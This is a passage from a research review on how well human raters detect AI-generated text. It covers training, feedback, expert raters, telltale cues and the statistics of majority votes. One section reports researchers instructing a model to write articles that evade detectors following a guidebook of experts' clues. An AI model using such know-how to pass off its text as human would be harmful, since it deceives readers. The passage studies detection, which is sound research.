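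How useful a cue is also depends on who the human writers are and which model produced the machine text. Grammar misled raters of Reddit stories and online profiles, but in *ArguGPT*, where the human essays came from people learning English, mistakes were a useful sign of a human author. The instructors recognised 84% of the weakest human essays and 71% of the strongest. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* reports that, with recent models, readers who rely largely on vocabulary and sentence structure can be highly accurate.

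### Which reasons earned points in the game?

The Real or Fake Text game measures more directly which reasons go with right answers. When players stopped at a sentence they thought was machine-generated, they could pick a reason from a list or write their own. Dugan and colleagues averaged the points for each reason over more than 14,000 rounds.

Grammar scored lowest of the reasons, averaging 1.78 points. The three best reasons were a breach of common sense, irrelevance to the earlier sentences and contradiction of an earlier sentence, which averaged between 2.53 and 2.57 points. These were also the three most common, making up nearly 60% of the reasons given. Dugan and colleagues also describe generic or uninteresting language as a poor guide.

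Rounds in which players gave a reason averaged 2.33 points, and players who cited grammar did clearly worse than others who gave a reason. They still beat random guessing, but scored only slightly higher than someone who always waits for the last sentence.

The three reasons with the highest averages all concern what the text says, which supports the move towards content that followed training with examples. Players also chose their reasons immediately after stopping, so they had less time to invent a justification. But their scores depend on more than the reason they gave. Careless players may have clicked on grammar because it came to mind first. Breaches of common sense made up 26% of the reasons in recipes but only 10% in news and stories, and players scored higher on recipes from the same model anyway, so part of the high average for common sense may be due to recipes.

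The game is also a poor test of whether repetition helps people identify machine-generated text, because Dugan and colleagues generated their text with a penalty for repeating words. The penalty largely removed that clue, but it could still have been useful in the texts from Clark and colleagues, who used GPT-3's default settings.

### Why a sound cue can fail on a short text

A cue is sound if it turns up more often in machine text than in human text. That is a fact about many texts taken together, and it may be of little help with the one in front of the reader. Suppose a share *a* of machine texts and a smaller share *b* of human texts contain the cue, and a rater answers "machine" whenever it appears and "human" otherwise. With equal numbers of each kind of text, the rater's expected accuracy is

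½*a* + ½(1 − *b*) = ½ + ½(*a* − *b*).

Repetition in the profiles studied by Jakesch and colleagues shows how small the benefit can be. Crowd workers marked 12.7% of AI-generated profiles and 7.1% of human ones as repetitive. About 64% of the marked profiles came from AI, so repetition is informative when it appears. But it is absent from 87% of the AI-generated profiles, so a rater who relied on it alone would be right only 52.8% of the time. The rule mentioned earlier reached 58.8% by combining repetition with nonsense and pooling the opinions of two or three people on most profiles.

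Those profiles had at most 90 words, and the passages that Clark and colleagues used were only slightly longer. A short passage may simply end before the model makes a mistake. Imagine a model that repeats itself once every 300 words on average and human writers who do so once every 600. If the repetitions fall at random, a 100-word passage contains at least one with probability

1 − e^(−100/300) ≈ 0.28

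for the model and 0.15 for the humans. A rater who has learned this perfectly sound cue, and spots every instance, would get about 56% right. At 500 words the same rule would give about 62%. The gain is modest because more than half of the human texts would by then contain a repetition too, so the rater would have to start counting them.

Content cues also depend on what the passage contains and what the reader knows. A reader can spot a contradiction only if both statements are in the passage, and can recognize a false claim only if they know it is false. Some raters of GPT-2 excerpts seem to have felt they lacked this kind of evidence. Ippolito and colleagues found that many were still unsure after reading the full excerpts.

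Longer texts alone don't solve the problem, since untrained readers in the study by Brown and colleagues did no better on longer GPT-3 articles. A reader must still notice the cue and interpret it correctly. But the arithmetic helps explain why content reasons doubled while accuracy rose by five points. Raters could have learned to look for the right faults and found that most 100-word passages had none, or that the human-written passages had the same faults.

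## Does training work on newer models?

In experiments with GPT-2 and GPT-3, training improved raters' accuracy modestly, and the short passages often contained no useful clue. Two studies from 2025 give more encouraging results on models released in 2024. In one, Czech speakers who saw the right answer after each judgment scored about ten percentage points higher than those who did not. In the other, the majority vote of five people who regularly used language models but had no training was wrong on one article in 300. Yet many recent studies find that readers' accuracy is close to chance, and practice alone seems to help little.

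### Seventeen pairs with the answers shown

*Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* is the published version of the Czech experiment by Milička and colleagues. They took texts from Koditex, a Czech collection that ranges from fiction and blogs to transcribed speech. They gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of each text and instructed it to continue in the same style, with no need for factual accuracy. They set the model to always pick the most likely next word. This produced 672 pairs of the 100-word continuations described earlier.

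The 254 participants were mostly students and volunteers from a laboratory's list, with an average age of 24. Each judged 17 random pairs, plus three used only to check attention, and rated their confidence in each answer on a seven-point scale. A random half saw the correct answer and their success rate after each pair, while the others saw their results only at the end. Neither group received an explanation or a list of clues.

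Accuracy was 65.1% with feedback and 55.4% without, a difference of 9.7 percentage points. Based on the published confidence intervals for the two figures, the margin of error on that difference is about 4.3 points either way. Feedback is the likely cause because people were randomly assigned, although seeing a score may also have made them try harder.

The Czech participants judged pairs of texts, which is easier than judging single texts, so their gain of 9.7 points can't be compared directly with the five points from explained examples. Under the standard model of such judgments, 65.1% on pairs corresponds to about 61% on single texts, and 55.4% to about 54%. That makes the gain roughly seven points on the scale that Clark and colleagues used, and the margins of error of the two experiments overlap widely.

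### What a slope of 0.053 means

The feedback group improved as it went along. Milička and colleagues measured this with logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of a right answer. If *p* is the probability of being right, the log-odds are

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)).

With feedback, the log-odds rose by 0.053 per pair. To turn that into percentages, suppose that accuracy was 65% at the ninth pair, the middle of the 17. The log-odds there are ln(0.65 ÷ 0.35) ≈ 0.62. The first pair came eight steps earlier and the last pair eight steps later, so the log-odds were

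0.62 − 8 × 0.053 ≈ 0.20 at the first pair, and

0.62 + 8 × 0.053 ≈ 1.04 at the last.

The formula *p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−log-odds)) converts the log-odds to probabilities of about 55% at the first pair and 74% at the last, a rise of a little over one percentage point per pair.

The feedback group's estimated starting point of 55% is almost the same as the average without feedback, which is what we would expect if both groups started at the same level and only the feedback group learned. The slope without feedback was −0.012, indistinguishable from zero, so people who judged 17 pairs without seeing the answers did not measurably improve.

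The 74% is much less certain than the overall average. The slope's confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.079, so the same calculation could give a rise from 60% to 70% or one from 50% to 78%. The steady rise is also an assumption of the model. Only about 127 people in each group judged each pair, so accuracy varied by several points from one pair to the next, and the feedback group was consistently ahead only in the second half. Nobody knows whether that group would have kept improving after the 17th pair.

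### A clue that pointed the wrong way

The human-written text was the more readable one in only about 30% of pairs. Participants tended to pick the more readable text as human, and feedback weakened this tendency. The odds ratios mentioned earlier allow a rough estimate of accuracy for pairs where the human text was more readable and for pairs where it was less readable. The estimate assumes the same 30% for both groups of participants and ignores the other variables in the regression.

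| Which text seemed easier to read | Share of pairs | Accuracy without feedback | Accuracy with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human text | 30% | 85% | 82% |
| The machine text | 70% | 43% | 58% |

By this estimate, the whole gain came from pairs in which GPT-4o's text was the easier of the two to read. Without feedback, people scored below chance on those pairs.

Someone who always picked the harder-to-read text as the human one would have been right about 70% of the time, more often than the average participant who received feedback. Participants already noticed which text read more smoothly and only had to learn that it was usually the machine-generated one.

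This could explain why telling people only the right answer worked here but not in the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, or for the Real or Fake Text class that got feedback without a detailed guide. Learning that they were wrong is enough to make someone reverse a clue they already use, but it helps less if they haven't noticed any difference between the texts. No experiment has tested this explanation, but one finding by Milička and colleagues supports it. Several people without feedback were consistently wrong, and no such cluster appeared in the feedback group. Someone who sees no difference between the texts should be right about half the time, so a very low score suggests that a person can tell the texts apart but has the labels reversed.

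Participants without feedback seem to have expected machine text to cover more topics, as well as to have the stiff style mentioned earlier. Such expectations help only when the machine text fits them, and otherwise mislead. Among participants with feedback, a shift from particular things towards generalities was the only one of eight style measures that predicted accuracy. That would be a sensible clue, but with eight measures, at least one will pass the usual 5% threshold by luck about one time in three.

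The link between confidence and accuracy changed more clearly. Without feedback, the log-odds of being right fell by 0.14 with each step up the seven-point confidence scale, so the most confident answers had less than half the odds of being right that the least confident had. People who chose the top of the scale were right less than half the time. With feedback, the log-odds rose by 0.09 per step. That rise is not statistically significant on its own, but the two slopes differ by more than three standard errors.

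Average confidence was nearly the same in both groups, at 4.2 with feedback and 4.3 without. But among people who received feedback, high confidence was no longer a sign that they were likely to be wrong.

### What the participants may not have learned

Every pair of texts was new, so whatever participants learned carried over to texts they hadn't seen before. But Milička and colleagues tested only machine texts from GPT-4o, generated with one instruction and one setting. A participant who learned that the smoother text is the machine's may have learned only how GPT-4o writes Czech under those conditions.

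They also did not test people again later, or without feedback after the training. They did not try single texts, where the lesson about readability would be harder to apply. Since no group received explanations, the experiment can't show whether people would have learned more from 17 answers with explanations than from 17 without.

Shulman and colleagues found no effect from explaining the answers, but their participants had only three practice replies. If they learned at the rate seen in the Czech study, three rounds would add about four points, too few for a study of that size to detect reliably. The two results are therefore compatible, and the number of rounds may explain much of the difference.

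### Five people who missed one article in 300

For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid nine freelancers $2 per text to judge English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half the articles came from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. A language model wrote a counterpart to each from its title, subtitle, length and where it was published. The freelancers judged the articles one at a time, highlighted telling passages and explained each verdict in a paragraph, but never learned whether they were right.

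Five people judged the first 60 articles, half of which GPT-4o had written. Four of the five never used language models, or used them only for tasks other than writing. These four caught 57% of the machine-generated articles but also mislabeled about 52% of the human ones as machine-generated, so they did hardly better than guessing. They still rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The fifth person edited machine-generated text every day and scored almost perfectly. The researchers then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, who did about as well.

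These five "experts" then judged 240 more articles. Some of the machine texts came from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and some from o1-pro, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. The averages in the table are calculated from the five people's individual results.

| Source of the machine articles | Average hit rate | Average false-alarm rate | Hit rate of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
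| GPT-4o | 93% | 3% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 10% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 95% | 4% | 100% |
| o1-pro | 79% | 3% | 97% |
| o1-pro, instructed to evade detection | 74% | 7% | 100% |

The experts' majority vote was correct on every human-written article and wrong on only one machine-generated article, which was by o1-pro. Individually, the experts were less accurate. They averaged about 91%, with scores ranging from 79% to 96%.

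If five people were each wrong 9% of the time, independently of one another, their majority vote would be wrong in about 0.7% of cases, or two articles in 300. The near-perfect vote is therefore what one would expect from five good raters who make different mistakes. Their explanations suggest why the mistakes differed. One paid attention to names, another to whether the quotations sounded natural, and a third to how the article flowed and why anyone would have written it.

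The number of articles is large enough to show that these five people were good at the task, but five people are a small sample, so the results are much weaker evidence about frequent users in general. Russell and colleagues also chose the first expert partly for that person's score on the first batch. This selection can't explain the later results, because the remaining articles were new to everyone.

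### The clues that gave newer models away

The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, originality in 24% and quotations in 22%. They knew words that models overuse, such as "testament", "crucial" and "vibrant". They also recognised patterns such as "not only … but also", lists of exactly three things and vaguely hopeful endings. In machine-generated articles, every quoted expert seemed to talk the same way. Human journalists repeatedly used "says", while the models switched between words like "notes" and "explains".

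Most of these cues concern form, which Clark and colleagues had mostly warned raters against relying on in 2021. The four non-experts also judged by form, but they wrongly took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI and expected people to write more grammatically than machines. The experts knew that published human writing contains more small errors than machine text. Neither group seems to have relied much on factual accuracy, which the 2021 instructions had recommended checking.

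The names Emily and Sarah were a stronger clue than any known for GPT-3. A character with one of these names appeared in 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude articles. If only a few per cent of human articles contained either name, a rater who checked only for these names would be right about 80% of the time on GPT-4o. Only one of the five experts noticed the clue, which is a good sign for training because a teacher could explain it in a sentence. But it would have been useless a few months later, since o1-pro tended to use the names of real people.

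Russell and colleagues tried two ways of disguising machine text. One was paraphrasing the GPT-4o articles, which did not make them harder for experts to detect. Experts mentioned typical AI vocabulary in 88% of their correct explanations for paraphrased articles, compared with 70% for the originals, so the paraphrasing may have added words typical of the model.

For the other disguise, the researchers paid each expert $45 for a list of the clues they used, compiled the lists into a guidebook and gave it to o1-pro. They told the model to write articles that would get past a detector following the guidebook. Experts then mentioned vocabulary less often, and they gave the lowest possible confidence rating to 15% of their answers. Four of them still caught between 87% and 100% of the articles. The model had avoided invented names but still gave people titles such as "Dr." and "Prof." more often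 than journalists do.

The fifth expert caught 87% of the GPT-4o articles and all of Claude's, but only 17% of o1-pro's and none of the disguised ones. O1-pro's frequent contractions and slang misled the expert, who believed they were signs of a human author. The expert never mentioned formality when judging Claude's articles or the paraphrased ones, but mentioned it in two thirds of the explanations for o1-pro's articles and 83% of those for the disguised ones.

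This expert resembles the Czech participants who were consistently wrong, and the case is the best reason to think that even experienced raters need feedback. The expert's clue had stopped working, and nothing in the task revealed this. Seeing a few answers corrected might have been enough to expose the problem. Russell and colleagues expect that feedback would improve their experts, but did not test it.

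Another expert, who had never used Claude, relied heavily on typical AI vocabulary. In the Claude batch, this person's hit rate fell to 80% and false-alarm rate rose to 30%. Three other experts who had never used Claude caught at least 97% of its articles. So most of the skill carried over to an unfamiliar model, but knowledge of the words one model tends to use carried over less well.

### Why didn't frequent use help the Czech participants?

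Milička and colleagues asked people how often they worked with AI, on an eight-point scale from never to every day. Their answers did not predict accuracy in either group. This seems to contradict the American result, where regular users were right about 95% of the time on GPT-4o and the others about 52%.

The Czech estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. For participants without feedback, the confidence interval includes accuracy gaps of up to about 24 points between people at opposite ends of the scale, but it excludes a gap of more than 40 points, at least if accuracy changes steadily with use. So the two studies disagree, and there are several possible reasons.

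The way each study measured AI use may well explain why their results differ. American participants who never used language models and those who used them only for tasks other than writing both fell into the group of poor raters. A Czech student who asked an AI for computer code every day would have counted as a top user but might have read little of its prose. Knowing how AI writes may matter more than using it often. Among the Czech participants without feedback, those who agreed more strongly that AI writes grammatically were right more often. This was the only one of nine attitudes that predicted their accuracy, and the American experts, unlike the non-experts, also knew that AI writes grammatically.

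Length probably matters as well, because a short text may not contain the clue. If a telltale word appears at random in machine text, on average once every 200 words, it is missing from 5% of 600-word articles but from 61% of 100-word excerpts. Complete articles also have endings and several quotations to compare.

The models' tasks also differed. They wrote the American articles from a title and could use their usual style, while GPT-4o had to imitate a 500-word sample of a particular author's writing for the Czech texts. Someone who knows how ChatGPT normally writes may not recognise its text within another person's blog.

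Language is a less convincing explanation. A list of overused English words doesn't help with Czech texts, but *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026) reports that 19 people averaged 87.6% accuracy across nine languages. The researchers were looking for the upper limit of human ability, so these were not typical readers. They found that human texts were more concrete, more varied and more attentive to cultural nuance. Explaining these differences in the models' prompts narrowed the gap in over half the cases but did not close it.

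The American experts may also have been unusually careful. They were paid professionals who had to justify every answer in a paragraph, while some of the Czech students took part for course credit. But effort alone was not enough, because the four non-experts worked under the same pay and requirements as the experts and still did only about as well as guessing.

Knowing the subject isn't enough to recognize machine-generated text. In one study in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, coaches often couldn't tell whether a person or an AI had written a half-marathon training plan. In another, eight experienced reviewers struggled to tell human from AI abstracts on shoulder and elbow surgery. These results fit the idea that raters need experience of machine text, whatever its topic. But nobody has yet varied length, language and type of use in one experiment, so how much each contributes is a guess.

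### Does practice help without any teaching?

If people learn to recognize machine text by reading it, judging a lot of it might help. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, collected judgments from 214 people on 500 texts in ten genres, half of them written by several language models. After removing poor-quality answers, they had 7,943 judgments, or about 37 per person. People were right around 59% of the time and leaned slightly towards answering "human". They did better on factual and highly structured genres, and their accuracy also depended on which model had written the text.

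Researchers found a learning effect of 0.1–0.2% and called it practically negligible. Their description suggests that this was the total gain, since the same gain per text would add up to about four to seven points over 37 texts, which would be worth having. Participants could also pick labels to justify their answers, such as monotony or a lack of coherence, but doing so made almost no difference to accuracy. Two detection programs scored 88% on the same texts.

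In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth and colleagues report that participants improved at first but got worse after about 30 texts. The machine-generated texts came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and three smaller open models. The evidence for the decline comes from few people, because three quarters of the participants judged no more than 22 items. The paper also says that 1,054 people made at least five judgments each, which would total at least 5,270, but it counts only 2,318.

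A later paper, *Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), weakens the claim further. It analysed 2,438 judgments by 504 people on the same platform. Accuracy about the source stayed near 56% throughout, so people didn't learn to identify it better. Their accuracy in telling real news from fake fell from 71% over the first ten items to 61% over items 21 to 30. If people tired, it affected their judgments of truth but not of authorship. Both papers refer to the same archived data, so the later one is more a correction than a second experiment.

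*Can Humans Tell?* included too little human writing to support its broader conclusion that people cannot distinguish human from machine text at all. Machines produced about 98% of the texts, so if people saw the texts in the same proportions, they made only roughly 46 judgments of human writing. With so few, the margin of error on the difference between human and machine ratings is about plus or minus 0.3 standard deviations. The study could easily have missed an ability as large as the one raters showed on GPT-3 stories after training with explained examples.

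The 56% is hard to interpret for the same reason. At least 96% of the judgments in *Interrupting the Chain* concerned machine texts, so accuracy there is almost the same as the hit rate and would rise if people merely became more suspicious. This also makes it hard to explain why answers that took longer than 34 seconds were right 56% of the time and faster ones 48%. People who took longer may have read better, or they may have been more inclined to answer "machine".

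### Readers in 2026

The newest model in these experiments on training and expertise is o1-pro, from late 2024. It is old by the end of 2026, and the clues that helped people identify its text may not work for newer models. Studies published in 2026 don't settle whether people can still recognize text from those models.

Some studies still find the pattern that Clark and colleagues saw with GPT-3, in which people seem to be guessing and lean towards "human". *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) cites an experiment by Richter and Larsson in which people correctly identified 67% of human texts but as few as 32% of machine texts. If both figures describe the same set of judgments, people labelled about a third of both the human and the machine texts as machine-generated, which is consistent with guessing.

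Two raters did much better on text that people had submitted as their own. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), researchers surveyed people on the crowdwork sites Prolific and Mechanical Turk and looked for answers generated by a language model. The raters worked independently and together suspected 17.9% of the answers in the main part of the study. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72, whereas raters of GPT-3 text had never exceeded 0.11. The researchers report a high level of success but attribute it more to the respondents than to the raters, since few who used a model seem to have tried to hide it. A respondent who asked the model for a shorter, less polished answer would have been harder to catch.

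## Should studies that rely on human judges train them this way?

In a 2021 paper, Clark and colleagues recommend that researchers who use people to evaluate generated text train them with explained examples if the study can't avoid small tasks on a crowdwork site. They also advise researchers to ask raters for their reasons, publish the training they gave, and test whether a text is useful instead of whether it seems human. Explained examples take little effort and are better than no training, but even with a five-point gain, a single rater's verdict is still close to a guess, and some alternatives have done much better.

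### Examples, reasons and disclosure

The argument for examples is that they show raters how good machine text can be and how carefully they must read. Attempts to repeat old evaluations also support giving raters guidance. Ehud Reiter, who studies text generation at the University of Aberdeen, describes a workshop where several teams reran published experiments (Reiter, in *Human eval*, 2024). Raters who lacked clear instructions, training or examples interpreted the task in different ways, which made the results hard to replicate. One team's raters counted redundancies and got very different totals from the original study, partly because it was unclear how to count a repeated phrase. But examples may not help with unfamiliar cases. Another team's raters saw a few examples of fluency and still disagreed about whether "see etchplain" was a fluent definition of "etchplain".

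Examples also go out of date. The explanation for the GPT-3 story about the man in the silence cited repetition and a lack of direction, while the skilled raters of 2025 relied mostly on overused words and sentence patterns. A new model may need new examples, and someone must first work out how its text differs from human writing. Mechanical Turk itself closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026), though the advice also covers similar sites.

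Asking raters for reasons can reveal that they are judging by something other than what the researcher had in mind. It also encourages them to read. Russell and colleagues wanted a paragraph on every article partly because Mechanical Turk workers in an earlier study had "read" long texts in seconds. The main objection is that stated reasons can mislead. Raters can also get a language model to write them. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which up to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used AI for their tasks. Reasons are therefore no longer good proof that anyone read the text, though they are still a good way to discover that raters have misunderstood the task.

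The case for publishing the training is simpler. Examples, pairs and instructions had different effects on hits, false alarms and confidence, so readers can't interpret an accuracy figure without knowing what the raters saw first. Shimorina and Belz's *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) provides a standard form that asks what training or practice evaluators had, including any explanation on the start page. Filling it in takes time, and a completed form doesn't mean the preparation was adequate. In the datasheet for *JUDGEBERT* (2025), a paper on whether legal sentences keep their meaning, the researchers answered that evaluators needed no legal training because they already knew the field. Readers learn more from that answer about the evaluators' background than about their preparation for the task.

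### Is usefulness a better test?

Clark and colleagues prefer tests of usefulness because untrained raters mostly judged form, which GPT-3 already handled well. Someone who needs a text for a purpose has more reason to pay attention to its content. One of their examples is *TuringAdvice* (2020), in which workers read about a real situation from Reddit and judged whether a machine's advice or a person's was more helpful. Three workers judged each case, and the majority decided. *TuringAdvice* still gave workers a qualification exam and feedback, so testing for usefulness didn't remove the need to prepare raters.

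A stricter test measures what happens when people use the text. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, describes a study of health questions in which language models did well when they received the scenario directly or talked to a simulated user. They did much worse with real people, who often explained their problems confusingly. Ratings of how human the answers sounded would not have revealed this. Reiter also notes that machine text is sometimes better than human text, so similarity to human writing is a poor measure of quality.

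The usual objection is cost. Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao (2020), in *Evaluation of Text Generation*, call tests in a practical task the most meaningful kind, but say they can be expensive and difficult to run. Few researchers run them. *Hierarchical Evaluation Framework* (2023) reviewed 173 papers. Of these, 153 had people judge only the qualities of the output, 7 tested only how well the system worked in a practical task, and 13 did both.

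A more serious objection is that usefulness is the wrong measure when the concern is deception. A fraudulent email can do harm because it seems to come from a person, and Jakesch and colleagues cite research in which people disclosed more private information to machines they perceived as human. Researchers who study this risk have to ask judges whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

A study that tests whether a text would fool the public should use untrained raters. Even they know that some of the texts are machine-generated, a warning that the target of a fraud doesn't get. Trained or skilled raters are useful for testing whether anyone could recognize the text as machine-generated, and a study can include both groups.

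### What a reliable verdict would cost

Clark and colleagues set raters' pay at an estimated $10 an hour. For five judgments, each rater earned $1.25 with no training or with instructions, $1.75 with examples, and $2.25 with comparison. Examples therefore added 50 cents, or three minutes' pay, per rater. For 390 raters, the total rises from $487.50 to $682.50, which is affordable for a study that needs only an average over many judgments.

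A reliable verdict on each text costs far more. Suppose 45 raters judge a text, each has a 55% chance of being right, and their answers are independent. On average 45 × 0.55 = 24.75 of them are right, with a standard deviation of

√(45 × 0.55 × 0.45) ≈ 3.34.

A majority takes at least 23 right answers. The boundary between 22 and 23 is 22.5, which is

(24.75 − 22.5) ÷ 3.34 ≈ 0.67

standard deviations below the average. About 75% of a bell curve lies above that point, so the majority is right about 75% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for each kind of training.

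| Training | Pay per judgment | Accuracy | Raters needed for 75% | Pay per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.25 | 50% | No number is enough | – |
| Instructions | $0.25 | 52% | About 285 | About $71 |
| Examples | $0.35 | 55% | About 45 | About $16 |
| Comparison | $0.45 | 53% | About 125 | About $56 |

If each rater judged five texts, judging 100 texts after training with examples would take 900 raters and cost $1,575, plus the site's fees. These numbers are very sensitive to accuracy. The 55% accuracy has a margin of error of about 2.2 percentage points, which alone would put the number of raters needed per text between about 20 and 145. The differences between the three kinds of training may also be due to chance.

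The larger problem is that the calculation treats all texts as equally hard. In the original GPT-3 study, only 12% of raters correctly identified the article about the United Methodist Church. A majority of 45 such raters would almost certainly be wrong, and adding more raters would make a wrong majority even more likely. Even after training with examples, raters recognised only 45% of machine-generated news. If those articles were all equally hard, the majority of 45 raters would be right only 25% of the time.

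The published agreement between raters gives a rough idea of how much this matters. After training with examples, Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.06. That implies that the share of raters who judge a text correctly varies between texts with a standard deviation of about

√0.06 × √(0.55 × 0.45) ≈ 0.12.

If these shares follow a bell curve centered on 55%, they exceed 50% for only about two thirds of texts. A majority vote of 45 raters would then be right about 64% of the time, and adding raters could not raise that above about 66%. Majority votes could reach 75% only if alpha were roughly 0.02 or lower.

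Jakesch and colleagues found that raters also share some mistaken beliefs. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) explains that voting works when individual errors cancel out, which shared errors don't do. The 2019 study of product reviews shows this effect. Individual raters were right 66.6% of the time, so a majority of five independent raters should have been right about 79% of the time. The actual figure was 72.6%, so voting brought only about half the expected gain.

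### Better raters, longer training, pay and discussion

The strongest evidence is for choosing skilled raters. In the study by Russell and colleagues, the majority vote of five regular users of language models missed one article in 300. Each rater earned $2 per article, so a verdict from all five cost $10. That is less than the $15.75 for 45 trained crowd workers, although the articles were longer, the models were newer and the price leaves out the work of finding such people. Researchers who copy this approach should test candidates on texts of known origin. They should also repeat the test for each new model, since one of the five missed most of o1-pro's articles, though Russell and colleagues did not try such retesting.

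Some evidence also supports longer training with a qualification test, but it comes from a different task. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) looked for Mechanical Turk workers who could judge summaries on six qualities, such as grammar and faithfulness to the article. The training illustrated each quality with good and bad examples, and workers had to restate the instructions in their own words. They then rated three summaries, and the researchers compared these ratings with their own. Only 26 of 200 workers passed, and 12 of them completed a further task of about an hour. The process cost $514, or about $43 for each of those 12.

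The 12 workers agreed with one another better than three researchers did on the same task, but their judgments matched those of experts less well than Zhang and colleagues had hoped. A procedure that selects for agreement can therefore leave shared errors in place. The design also can't separate the effect of training from that of selection, because everyone was trained and only the best workers continued. This kind of qualification has only been proposed for detecting machine-generated text. The closest evidence comes from the students' group walk-through, which didn't require them to pass a test.

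There is little evidence that paying for correct answers improves accuracy on its own. Participants in the study by Jakesch and colleagues were still close to chance when offered a bonus for accuracy. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a similar result for another rating task, where accuracy was 67.3% without a bonus and 68.9% with one, which was not a statistically significant difference. The Real or Fake Text students whose class credit depended on their scores did improve, but they also had a detailed guide. Combining pay with teaching is reasonable, but nobody has tested it properly.

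Raters can also discuss a text instead of voting separately. *Collaborative Evaluation of Deepfake Text with Deliberation-Enhancing Dialogue Systems* (2025) reports that working in groups improved results by 10 to 15% in an earlier experiment by Uchendu and colleagues. In the newer study, groups again identified machine-generated paragraphs more accurately than individuals did, but a chatbot meant to improve their discussions made little difference overall. Discussion lets one person point out a clue that others missed, but it can also spread a mistake. A researcher could collect separate answers before the discussion to see which happened.

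### What papers report about their raters

Readers of a published evaluation often can't tell how the researchers prepared the raters. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) coded 284 papers by hand against 20 criteria. The papers came from major conferences on language processing in 2024 and 2025, and all used people to evaluate longer generated texts. Half the papers reported seven or fewer of the criteria, and none reported all 20.

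| Detail | Share of papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| Number of texts judged | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Instructions to raters | 52% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Any procedure to ensure quality | 22% |
| Standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | 10% |

Rater training is not one of the 20 criteria. It appears only as an example of a procedure to ensure quality, alongside pilot studies and repeated checks, so the 22% includes papers that used other procedures instead. Some researchers may also have trained their raters without mentioning it. The study therefore can't show how common training is. Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information, however incomplete, so the table probably makes reporting look better than it is.

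Their own preparation involved much more than three practice texts. Over three weeks of training, three contributors coded ten papers, discussed disagreements with the lead researchers and then coded five more. They reached 73% agreement on concrete questions such as whether a paper states how much raters were paid.

Among the papers that gave the number of raters, the median was three. In most of these evaluations, the raters judged qualities such as relevance or correctness, not whether a human or a machine wrote the text. If three raters did judge who wrote a text, and each had a 55% chance of being right, their majority would be right only about 57% of the time, even if they answered independently.

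Human evaluation is also becoming less common in this field. Based on counts that Mei and colleagues made with the help of language models, about 61% of papers on longer generated texts used it in 2023, compared with 43% in 2025. Half of the hand-coded papers used language models as judges. Researchers increasingly use human ratings to check those automated judges, so raters' mistakes can distort the check. Mei and colleagues found no obvious improvement in reporting among papers that used human ratings this way.
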